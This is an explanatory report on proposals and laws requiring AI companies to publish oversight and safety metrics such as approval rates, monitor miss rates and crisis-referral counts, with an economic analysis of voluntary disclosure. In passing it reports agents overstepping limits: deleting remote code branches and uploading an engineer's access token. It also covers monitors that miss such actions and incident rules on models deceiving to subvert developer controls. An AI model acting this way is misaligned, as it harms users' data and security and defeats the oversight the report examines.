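# Mandatory public disclosure of AI product safety and oversight metrics

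## What approval, oversight and safety figures measure

AI companies collect figures on how people supervise their chatbots and AI agents and on how often these products cause harm. They publish a few of these figures, mostly voluntarily. Mandatory public disclosure would legally require publication. AI agents are language models with tools that let them act for a user by running programs, editing files or sending messages.

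Approval rates can be calculated from users' responses to permission requests, such as those made by Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. For example, a programmer asks Claude Code to clean up a project, and it asks permission to run a command that deletes files. When the programmer clicks "Yes", Claude Code logs the name of the tool, the decision ("accept") and a label for the decision's source. According to *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's documentation for this log, a prompt that the user dismisses without answering counts as a rejection. Customers can export the detailed log to their own systems. Anthropic separately receives usage data, which its data policies describe as operational metrics without code or file paths. It has published approval rates for the product, so it evidently counts these decisions too.

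If the programmer had clicked "Yes, and don't ask again", the log would show that choice once. Later commands that match the saved rule run without a prompt, so one click can cover hundreds of actions that nobody looks at. In an interactive session, these commands appear under the label "config", as do commands that company policy or an automated classifier let through.

### User approval, oversight and safety performance

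The approval rate is the share of an agent's requests for permission that the user accepts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions. Saved rules allow 60 of them, and the agent asks permission for the other 40. If the user accepts 38, the approval rate is 95%. Dividing every "accept" in the log by every decision would give 98%, but that figure includes 60 actions that no person saw.

Even a correctly calculated high approval rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may be proposing sensible actions or the user may have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the second possibility, in which people who must click through many routine requests stop paying close attention to them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of any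 design that reduces the user to an approver.

Two more approval figures are the auto-approve rate and the interruption rate. The auto-approve rate is usually the share of sessions in which the agent is set to act without asking about each step. The interruption rate is the share of an agent's turns that the user stops midway, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that both rates rise as users gain experience. Its researchers think that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

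Oversight figures measure how well human or automated reviewers check an AI system's actions. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. Neither means much without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the product useless. A company could also report what share of its agents' activity it monitors at all. That share may often be low. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume businesses now deploy them.

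The last oversight figure is the rate of human intervention. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two formulas for it. One is the share of tasks in which a supervisor stepped in, (1/N) Σhᵢ, and the other is total interventions divided by the total steps the agent took, ΣHᵢ / ΣTᵢ. The two can move in opposite directions. If an agent moves from 10-step tasks to 100-step tasks, and supervisors go from stepping in once every five tasks to once every two, the first figure worsens from 20% to 50% while the second improves from 2% to 0.5%.

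Safety performance figures measure harm and failed protection. An incident is a single event, such as those in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior, where one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A prevalence figure estimates the share of users or conversations that show a given problem, such as signs of suicidal intent, in a given period. A safeguard failure occurs when a protection should have worked but did not, for instance when a chatbot fails to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line.

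### Denominators, definitions and detection

All these figures need a denominator, such as the number of sessions or users. Suppose a coding agent deletes something its user wanted to keep 50 times in one month. Over 10 million sessions, that is one deletion per 200,000 sessions, which the company can fairly call rare. Over 200,000 users, it is one per 4,000 users. But if all 50 deletions happened in the 2,500 sessions in which the agent ran on auto-approve with access to a live database, the rate in those sessions is 1 in 50, which few businesses would tolerate. All three rates are correct, and a customer deciding whether to give the agent access to a live database needs the last one.

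A small percentage of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the user percentage alongside a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

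A rate also depends on what counts as an event. OpenAI gave two estimates for suicide, 0.15% of users in a week and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Because the two figures count different things and divide by different totals, neither can be derived from the other. Judging whether the chatbot responded well is even harder, as the clinicians OpenAI hired agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

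Counts of rare events also depend on how accurately a system detects them. OpenAI's researchers mention a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really show the problem, and recall, the share of problem conversations that the system flags. When events are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the raw count. Suppose 100 of a million conversations show a true emergency, and a detector classifies 99% of emergencies and 99% of ordinary conversations correctly. It flags 99 of the emergencies and 9,999 ordinary conversations, so fewer than 1% of the flags are real. An analyst can correct for this (true events ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall), but only with decent estimates of precision and recall, so a count published without them is almost impossible to interpret.

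Raw incident counts also give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that companies combine automated anomaly detection with monitoring of usage patterns and structured human review of serious alerts. A company that does this will probably find more incidents than a rival that waits for complaints, and its higher count will make it look more dangerous.

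### Deployed products and pre-release tests

Much of what companies publish about safety comes from tests on a model before release, which do not measure how often it fails in daily use. OpenAI's automated tests scored its updated model as 91% compliant with the company's desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For real traffic, OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory responses about self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many conversations still go badly.

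Catch rates are especially hard to measure on live traffic, because a company would need a complete list of the dangerous actions, including those its reviewer missed. Companies instead test on collections of known dangerous actions, so the result depends on the collection. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which an automated system rather than the user reviews each risky action. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports another miss rate, from attacks that an outside lab built to defeat the classifier, and warns against taking it for the rate on real traffic.

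Figures from a deployed product describe real use, which no test before release can fully reproduce. Their weakness is that they reflect the user and the product's design as well as the model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that a developer can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its abilities. If a company changes a default setting, its approval rate can change even if the model and the users stay the same. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An approval rate from those prompts covers a much smaller and less typical set of requests than one from when the agent asked about nearly everything.

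### Publishing, reporting and auditing

"Disclosure" and "transparency" can refer to three different duties. A company may have to publish figures, report them to a regulator in confidence, or open its records to an auditor.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* calls for public reports that define each category of harmful output, explain how the company detects it and state how often it occurred, much as social media companies already do for harmful posts. Anyone could then compare companies or track one over time, although publishing the numbers does not verify them. Companies may also withhold parts of what they disclose. A Lawfare article on four bills that would make developers publish their safety plans cites developers' ability to redact trade secrets as a reason to doubt that the bills would work.

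Reports to a regulator can include details too sensitive to publish. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, expect some information about harms to go only to specific regulators, and they worry about privacy if governments start scanning people's chatbot conversations. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned an official to design a process for flagging incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A company could comply fully with such a process without its customers learning anything.

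Unlike a reader, or a regulator who receives a form, an auditor can examine how the company produced the number. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by secureainow, describes a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as an example for Congress to follow. The assessors had access to internal models and proprietary information, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organizations in a September letter asking the Senate to require independent audits (ARI, 2026). However, a law requiring audits could leave approval rates and incident counts as private as they are now, because an audit need not produce any regular public figure.

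### The dispute over compulsion

Supporters of mandatory disclosure claim that companies otherwise publish what flatters them, in forms that nobody can compare, and that only a legal duty will produce figures the public can use. Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, has written that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted in Raicu). Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, responding to OpenAI's mental health figures, wrote that occasional snapshots of self-selected metrics are not enough (Georgetown Law, 2025). They want consistent criteria and measurements over time, so that people can see whether harms are declining.

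The main objection to mandatory disclosure is that it would be expensive and might change little. *AI Model Facts*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm with a stake in the outcome, argues that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures make compliance extraordinarily expensive, and that small companies suffer most. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers disclosure of training data, finds that the law requires companies to disclose information without a means of ensuring its accuracy, and that companies can comply without changing their behavior in ways that would protect people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that some policy analysts also expect a federal transparency law to bring more lawsuits against AI companies.

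The United States has no general requirement that AI companies publish safety and oversight metrics. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no broad legal requirement that AI developers publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower duties apply when, for example, a security incident is material to a public company's investors or a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that discovers alarming behavior in its own tests may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no breach, investor impact or consumer harm and no sector-specific rule applies. Later that month, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain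 AI companies.

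## What laws and bills require firms to publish

As of December 2026, no US law requires an AI company to publish approval rates, interruption rates or miss rates. The closest legal requirement applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Several states will soon require their operators to report how many times the chatbot directed someone to a crisis service. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to officials. The table compares four state laws, a federal bill and two EU regulations.

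| Measure | Who must report | What | To whom, how often | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 (from January 1, 2027) | Companion chatbot operators | Number of crisis-referral notifications | Public, yearly | None required | Consumer protection suits |
| California SB 243 (reports from July 1, 2027) | Companion chatbot operators | Number of crisis-referral notifications | State office, which posts the data, yearly | None required | Private suits: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
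| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers; safety frameworks only above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | Frameworks and model reports public; incidents to the state within 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, serious incidents | Frameworks public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
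| H.R. 8094 (bill) | Providers of models with over 10 million monthly users, or that meet one of three other tests | Training data, known risks, test results | Public and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on a schedule set by rule | Optional | Existing FTC penalties |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, without undue delay | AI Office may evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
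| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | Content moderation counts and error indicators | Public, yearly or twice yearly | Yearly audit of the largest services | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Crisis-referral counts

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users who express them to a hotline or similar service. The operator must publish the details of the protocol on its website and in its app, and the number of crisis-referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. The bill passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5.

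The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, requires operators to send the same kind of count each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. That should make operators easier to compare than in Washington, where each publishes its number on its own site. Oregon also requires annual reports with the number of referrals, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

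The referral count goes up by one each time the chatbot directs someone to a crisis service. It therefore depends on how many users are in distress, how many of them the operator's detector recognizes, and how often the detector flags someone by mistake. For example, three chatbots might each have a million users and no false alarms. On chatbot A, users express suicidal thoughts in 2,000 conversations and the detector recognizes half of them, so the operator reports 1,000 referrals. Chatbot B has the same number of these conversations but its detector recognizes 90%, so its operator reports 1,800. Chatbot C has 3,600 of them and its detector recognizes half, so its operator also reports 1,800. B and C publish the same number, although B missed 200 conversations and C missed 1,800. A publishes the lowest number but missed 1,000 conversations, five times as many as B.

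False alarms raise the count further, but they are not necessarily a fault. Showing a hotline number to someone who does not need it does little harm compared with missing someone who does, so a careful operator may set its detector to go off easily. An operator could also lower its count by making the detector less sensitive, and neither state requires an estimate of how many conversations the detector missed.

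Neither state requires a denominator, such as the number of users. In California, an operator could not even add this number to the official report, because the statute limits the report to the listed items.

The count can still reveal a detector that barely works. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, puts the companion chatbot company Character.AI at more than 20 million users. If all of them used it weekly and showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at the 0.15% rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that would be about 30,000 people a week. A yearly count in the hundreds would then be hard to explain except by poor detection. Counts can also show a trend within one company if it does not change its detector.

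One company may have to report different numbers in different states. Washington's law requires operators' protocols to cover eating disorders as a form of self-harm, but California's does not mention them. Neither law specifies whether to count only users in the state, so one operator might report a worldwide total and another a local one. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Washington operators also may not know whether to count referrals from before the law took effect. If they don't have to, the first full-year figure will cover 2027 and appear in 2028.

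The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Operators would also have undergone regular independent audits and published a summary. By September 4, the updated analysis, also titled California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), listed a less revealing referral count in place of both numbers and no longer listed audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, and other trade associations had argued that the reporting and audit requirements would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Neither analysis gives a reason for the change.

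The number of times a chatbot brought up suicide would have been the most useful of these figures for judging the product. It rises when the chatbot behaves badly, so a company that measured it honestly could lower it only by improving the chatbot or losing users. A referral count mostly records how often a safeguard worked. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but no longer requires them to report how much they find.

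California's public health department expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff under both the July and September versions, so cost to the state does not seem to have been the obstacle.

Neither Washington nor California requires anyone to check the counts, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits. HB 2225 makes a violation an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Users can sue, but according to a commentary on LexBlog, Washington, unlike Oregon, sets no statutory damages, so a user would have to prove an actual loss. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages and legal fees. A family could plausibly bring such a case if a chatbot failed to show a suicidal user a hotline number, but it is harder to see who could prove injury from an annual count that was 20% too low.

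These laws also leave out most AI agents. California exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. Washington has a similar exemption for bots that do not build emotional relationships, and its definition of a user covers only personal use. Both laws almost certainly exclude a programmer's approvals in Claude Code.

It is unclear whether SB 243 covers general-purpose chatbots. It applies to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and TechNet asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview would qualify. The group complained that the definition still included general-purpose models, but the legislature's analysis contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions. If courts decide that SB 243 covers only such companion products, the companies that run the most widely used chatbots may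 not have to report on them.

A later California bill would go beyond automated referrals by requiring human review. Under the version that the California Assembly analyzed, a chatbot would stop responding after a user credibly expressed a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the message and decided what to do. Operators would report annually on how they implemented this requirement. Depending on what the reports had to include, they could provide the first legally required figures on how often human moderators intervene. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because it considered the definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

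### Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

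A framework sets out what a company plans to do but doesn't have to include results. A company can write that it monitors its agents for dangerous actions whether its monitor catches 95% of them or 40%. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could be liable for publishing a false catch rate in its framework, but it can avoid that liability by not publishing a rate.

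Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model if this causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent deleting a customer's database after an inattentive user clicked "Yes" would not normally qualify, however often it happened. From 2027, the office must produce a public annual summary with anonymized, aggregated information, but the public will not see the individual reports.

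*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims.

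After a year, much of the verification does not yet exist. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It treats some basic matters as implementation choices, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its authors are well informed but not all disinterested, since one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

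Oversight figures could most easily become part of this system through more detailed frameworks. If California came to expect measurements supporting each safeguard a framework claims, a developer that relied on human approval would have to give some evidence that people catch dangerous actions. SB 53 does not specifically require such evidence now.

New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Neither law requires developers to publish approval rates or catch rates, and California's doesn't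 either.

### Federal bills

The most detailed federal proposal is U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, which Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced in March. It would cover companies that provide a large general-purpose model meeting any one of four tests:

- more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach the model through another company's product
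- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- more than 10²⁶ operations in training
- high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to, for example, security, public health or civil rights

Fully open-source models would be exempt. The FTC would have a year after enactment to write the detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later.

The bill would require companies to publish information about training data, intended uses, foreseen risks, computing power and performance on standard tests, and to describe their precautions for questions on sensitive subjects such as medicine, weapons and elections. It would require only "information on adverse incident monitoring and response procedures" for incidents, so a company could apparently comply by describing how it handles incidents without disclosing how many it had. The required performance results come from tests, which companies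 may run themselves.

The FTC might also be able to require incident rates from deployed models, because the bill directs it to improve the transparency of models' "operations" both before release and "during the lifecycle of the system", and to reassess the rules every year. The bill would less naturally cover approval rates, because it regulates models, and permission requests are part of the products that companies build around them.

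H.R. 8094 permits fewer redactions than the safety-plan bills that Lawfare criticized. Companies could withhold information to protect security or public safety or to comply with federal law, but they would have to identify and justify each redaction. The bill lists no separate exception for trade secrets. Alston & Bird observes that the bill creates no new penalties, since the FTC would handle violations under its existing powers. The FTC would have to notify a company that the law covers it at least 14 days before taking enforcement action.

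TechNet, which opposed California's reporting requirements, told Bloomberg Government that it supports federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought that companies might welcome a federal standard but distrust rulemaking by an agency facing accusations of politicization. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* showed no action on the bill after its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

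The same deadline applies to the AI Systems Transparency Act, which Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford introduced in September. Gold reported on the bill before then, and Targeted News Service carried Britt's announcement of it. The bill would require public disclosure of "user data, safety safeguards and risks" (Walter, 2026, *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*). "User data" could mean statistics on how people use a product, which would bring approval rates closer to publication, or only how a company handles their personal information, which would not.

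The four senators had already asked for more information in December 2025, when they wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI, about the risks their chatbots pose to users (Alabama Political Reporter, *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies*, 2025). A letter published by the Office of Senator Britt calls model and system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels". It also urges companies to keep monitoring their models and disclosing new safety developments. This second request is closer to a regular metric, because an approval rate or incident rate can change every month as people use the product differently, while a nutrition label describes a product as it leaves the factory.

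Other bills would require companies to report to officials or auditors first. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Moran introduced in July 2026, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department after discovering certain dangerous incidents. PYMNTS reports that these include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. The chatbot laws don't require anyone to check the published number. This bill could address that weakness, but only if the reports contain numbers and the audits cover them.

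Federal legislation could also reduce what companies must disclose. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the override covered the chatbot laws, it could end the requirement to publish referral counts before most operators had published any. ARI and the other groups that wrote to the Senate that month asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states add to it. They warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

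### Voluntary audits and securities filings

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Figures from the audits would become public only if the standards required it or a company chose to release them. Before the accord, ARI and its co-signatories objected that earlier voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

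Companies could also disclose AI metrics in securities filings. In December 2025, an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended that the agency have public companies explain what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee its use. Companies would also report, where material, how AI affects their operations and consumers. The recommendation does not bind the SEC. Executives already face liability for misleading investors, so they could be held liable for misleading figures in these filings.

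Its main limitation is that it covers only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors may not care about a problem that matters greatly to users. The coding agent in the earlier example deleted data in 1 of every 50 sessions on auto-approve with access to a live database. That could ruin a small customer without noticeably affecting the revenue of a company the size of Google. The same rate might be material for a startup whose only product is that agent, but a startup whose shares are not publicly traded usually doesn't have to file regular reports with the SEC.

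### European Union rules

Most chatbots and coding agents fall outside the EU AI Act's "high-risk" categories, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. But the act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and since August 2025 their providers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers for violations a year later. Like California's incident reports, these reports go to officials, and the act does not require providers to publish incident rates.

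The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring firms to publish metrics. Online platforms must publish regular reports on how they moderate content, with counts of complaints and removals. Article 15 also requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. These indicators resemble the miss rates and false-positive rates of an AI agent's safeguards, although under the DSA they cover decisions about users' content. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU face the strictest rules once the Commission designates them. They must report every six months and pay for a yearly independent audit.

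The DSA was written for services that carry or index other people's content, so it is hard to apply to chatbots, which generate their own. A chatbot that searches the web can qualify as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. Even if a chatbot were designated, the standard reports would cover content moderation, not approval rates or miss rates for an agent's actions.

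## The economic theory of why firms stay silent and what compulsion changes

Because the law requires so few metrics, AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish. Economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, firms voluntarily publish nearly everything about the quality of their products, because buyers assume the worst about any firm that stays silent. This result is called unraveling. AI companies clearly hold figures that they don't publish, so at least one of the conditions must fail in their market. What a disclosure law could achieve depends on which condition fails.

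### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who knows a product's quality and can make statements about it that anyone can check afterwards at almost no cost. The seller cannot lie but can choose how much of the truth to tell. For example, suppose a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and the buyer cannot see inside. If the seller labels it "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

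The argument also works for a whole market. Suppose firms sell products worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally common, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay $50. Any firm with a product worth more than that gains by publishing its quality. The remaining silent firms' products are worth $25 on average, so buyers pay only $25 for them, and firms with products worth between $25 and $50 gain by publishing too. The price of a silent firm's product falls to $12.50, then $6.25, and so on until only the worst firm has no reason to publish.

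Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers in a competitive market would disclose everything. He was more interested in monopolists, because buyers know least about new products and a new product often has only one seller. He found that a monopolist would disclose everything too, because buyers can be suspicious of a seller's silence even with no rival product to compare.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also examines a case where the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If an AI company has 20 safety figures and its customers will read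 only five, the customers should expect to see the best five. A law that specifies which five to publish takes that choice away from the company.

If unraveling worked fully, a law requiring particular disclosures would add nothing to a law against lying. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review that concentrates on health care, education and finance, reports that unraveling often doesn't work in practice.

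### Where unraveling stops

One reason firms stay silent is that producing and communicating information costs money. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, list this among the usual explanations, along with the risk of helping competitors. They think the expense has become small, because firms communicate electronically and already produce a great deal of information for internal use. That seems right for approval rates, which come from decisions that companies already log, but it is less true of miss rates, which require special tests.

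Suppose publishing costs $10 in the market described above, and firms worth less than t dollars stay silent. Buyers then correctly expect a silent firm to be worth t/2 on average. A firm worth exactly t earns the same whether or not it publishes, so t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. The worst fifth of firms stay silent, and buyers pay them $10, their true average. If publishing cost $30, the threshold would be $60, and at $50 no firm would publish.

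Robert Verrecchia's models from the 1980s and 1990 support the same pattern. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarizes two of their results. A higher fixed cost raises the disclosure threshold, and more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. One of Anthropic's miss rates was measured on only 52 cases, so it is not very precise, and a company that withheld such a figure would lose relatively little.

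*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers hold back information that is useless to competitors, such as their own forecasts of annual earnings. Cost does not explain this. In Dye's model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has the information. A silent firm may be hiding a bad figure or may never have measured anything, and buyers can't penalize the first kind of firm without also penalizing the second.

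This uncertainty can protect many firms even if publishing is free. If only half the firms in the example had measured their quality, those that found it was below about $41 would stay silent, and buyers would pay them the same $41 as firms that had never measured. If 90% had measured it, the threshold would fall to about $24. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly finds that the threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has the information.

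Outsiders know that Anthropic can calculate an approval rate, because its documentation describes the log. They usually can't tell whether a chatbot company has estimated how many suicidal users its detector misses. A law could reduce this uncertainty by requiring companies to list which safety metrics they have measured, even if they don't publish the results. But such a law would also give companies a reason to stop measuring, unless it required them to measure certain things.

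Unraveling also fails if buyers don't treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either showed it to another player, the receiver, or stayed silent. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Under complete unraveling, every sender with a 2 or higher would have shown it, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

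Instead, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers. For example, if only senders with a 1 or 2 withheld, the average withheld number would be 1.5. If the receiver would guess 2.5, however, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. The senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

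Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. AI customers get little such feedback, because a miss rate that a company withholds usually stays secret. Policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, according to a summary of the research on VoxEU, an economics website. A regulator could try to do this by listing the companies that decline to publish a figure. But in a 2018 revision of the paper, aggregate information did not significantly change receivers' guesses, so such a list might have little effect.

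The experiment was also simpler than the market for AI products. Everyone knew that 5 was the best number, whereas it isn't obvious whether a high approval rate is good or bad. Consumers may therefore find a company's silence even harder to interpret than the receivers did. A large business with specialist buyers might interpret it better.

In the worked example, naive buyers lead many more firms to stay silent. Suppose half the buyers wrongly credit silent firms with the market average of $50, while the other half correctly expect t/2. A silent firm then earns an average of 25 + t/4. With the $10 publishing cost, t − 10 = 25 + t/4, so t is about 47. Nearly half the firms now stay silent, compared with a fifth when all buyers were skeptical. A third would stay silent even if publishing were free.

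### When compulsion is worthwhile

The effect of a law that makes every firm publish differs between the two versions of the example. Suppose 100 firms each sell one product. When all buyers are skeptical, the law makes 20 more firms publish, at a total cost of $200. Buyers save nothing on average, because they were already paying silent firms the right price. If the information changes only the price of each product, the law wastes money.

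Some of the voluntary publishing is wasteful too. The other 80 firms spend $800 to show that they are better than the silent ones, which raises their own prices and lowers the silent firms' prices but improves no product. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes that a free market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and that the government should subsidize sales without disclosure. Jovanovic advises caution because these results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent their quality.

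When half the buyers are naive, the law makes about 47 firms publish, at a cost of about $470. It also saves buyers about $620, because they had been paying silent firms about $37 for products worth $23 on average. But that $620 comes out of the firms' revenue, so society still loses $470 unless the disclosures change someone's behavior.

A disclosure law might also lead firms to improve their products. Without the law, a silent firm earns about $37 whether its product is worth $5 or $45, so it has no financial reason to improve within that range. If it raised its product's value from $5 to $60 and then published, it would gain only about $13. With the law, the same improvement would raise its revenue by $55. This is probably the best economic argument for making AI companies publish safety figures, provided that the figures measure safety well and buyers respond to them.

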